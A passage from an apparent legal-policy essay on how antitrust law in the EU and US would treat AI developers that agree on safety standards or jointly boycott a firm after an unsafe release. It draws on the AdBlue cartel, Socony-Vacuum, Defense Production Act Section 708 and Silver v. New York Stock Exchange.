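European law has similar rules, and one decision applied them to technology instead of prices. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean more exhaust between refills, but takes up space and costs more. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

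The carmakers had agreed to do less for the public than they could, so the case does not show that Europe would punish companies for making a product safer. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient machines, because customers and the environment would gain more than they lost. A joint promise not to release untested models resembles that agreement.

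Developers could still repeat the carmakers' offence by accident. If they agreed on five safety tests and then came to an understanding that nobody would run or advertise a sixth, the shared minimum would become a maximum, and they would have agreed not to compete by being safer. A limit on how capable models may become is harder to classify, because it restricts technical development, as the carmakers did, but for a reason closer to the washing-machine makers'. The companies would have to show that the benefits reach consumers and that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve them. The Commission can fine a company that gets this wrong up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

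### Officials in the room

The government's participation in the Accord may not protect developers from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that officials' knowledge or even quiet approval could not make the scheme legal. Only Congress, or someone using a power Congress had granted, could do that.

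A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a plan. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely and might influence a judge, but it does not bind the states or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would do more, because it gives companies that carry out a government-approved voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of masks and medicines during the pandemic. The president must find a threat to national defence, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and officials oversee the meetings. AI developers could in principle use the same procedure to agree on a response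 to an unsafe release. Trump has dismissed the warnings that would justify finding such a threat, so the procedure is probably unavailable for now.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not have this protection either. FINRA, on which the companies based it, can discipline stockbrokers with little antitrust risk because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Without such a supervisor, a standards body that punishes companies is more like the dress designers' guild. Even a body with some supervision can break antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or hearing his side. The exchange had regulatory duties under federal law, but the Supreme Court held that it had broken the Sherman Act because those duties did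 not justify refusing him a hearing.

An independent panel would lower the legal risk of publishing a finding, for the reasons the Court gave in the conduit case. Its members would gain nothing from a verdict against Alder, and Alder would have a chance to reply. A 2004 law also offers some protection to bodies that develop voluntary standards and check compliance with them, if their procedures are open and balanced. Courts judge these bodies under the rule of reason, and a body that has notified the agencies is liable only for single damages. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

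A boycott can still be illegal even if an independent panel triggers it. If all the developers have promised to cut off anyone the panel condemns, they have already agreed to a boycott, and the panel only decides when it begins. The developers would be much safer if the panel published its findings and each company decided for itself how to respond. The findings could still lead them to act at about the same time, which deterrence requires, without any promise about how they will react. Judges may suspect a secret agreement if every rival responds in the same way, particularly if the response costs each of them money that it would not have given up alone, so each company should record its own reasons.

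The same applies to suppliers. A cloud company that reads the panel's finding and drops Alder because it fears blame for the next accident breaks no antitrust law. If Birch had called the cloud company first and they had agreed that it would drop Alder, both might have to defend the decision in court.
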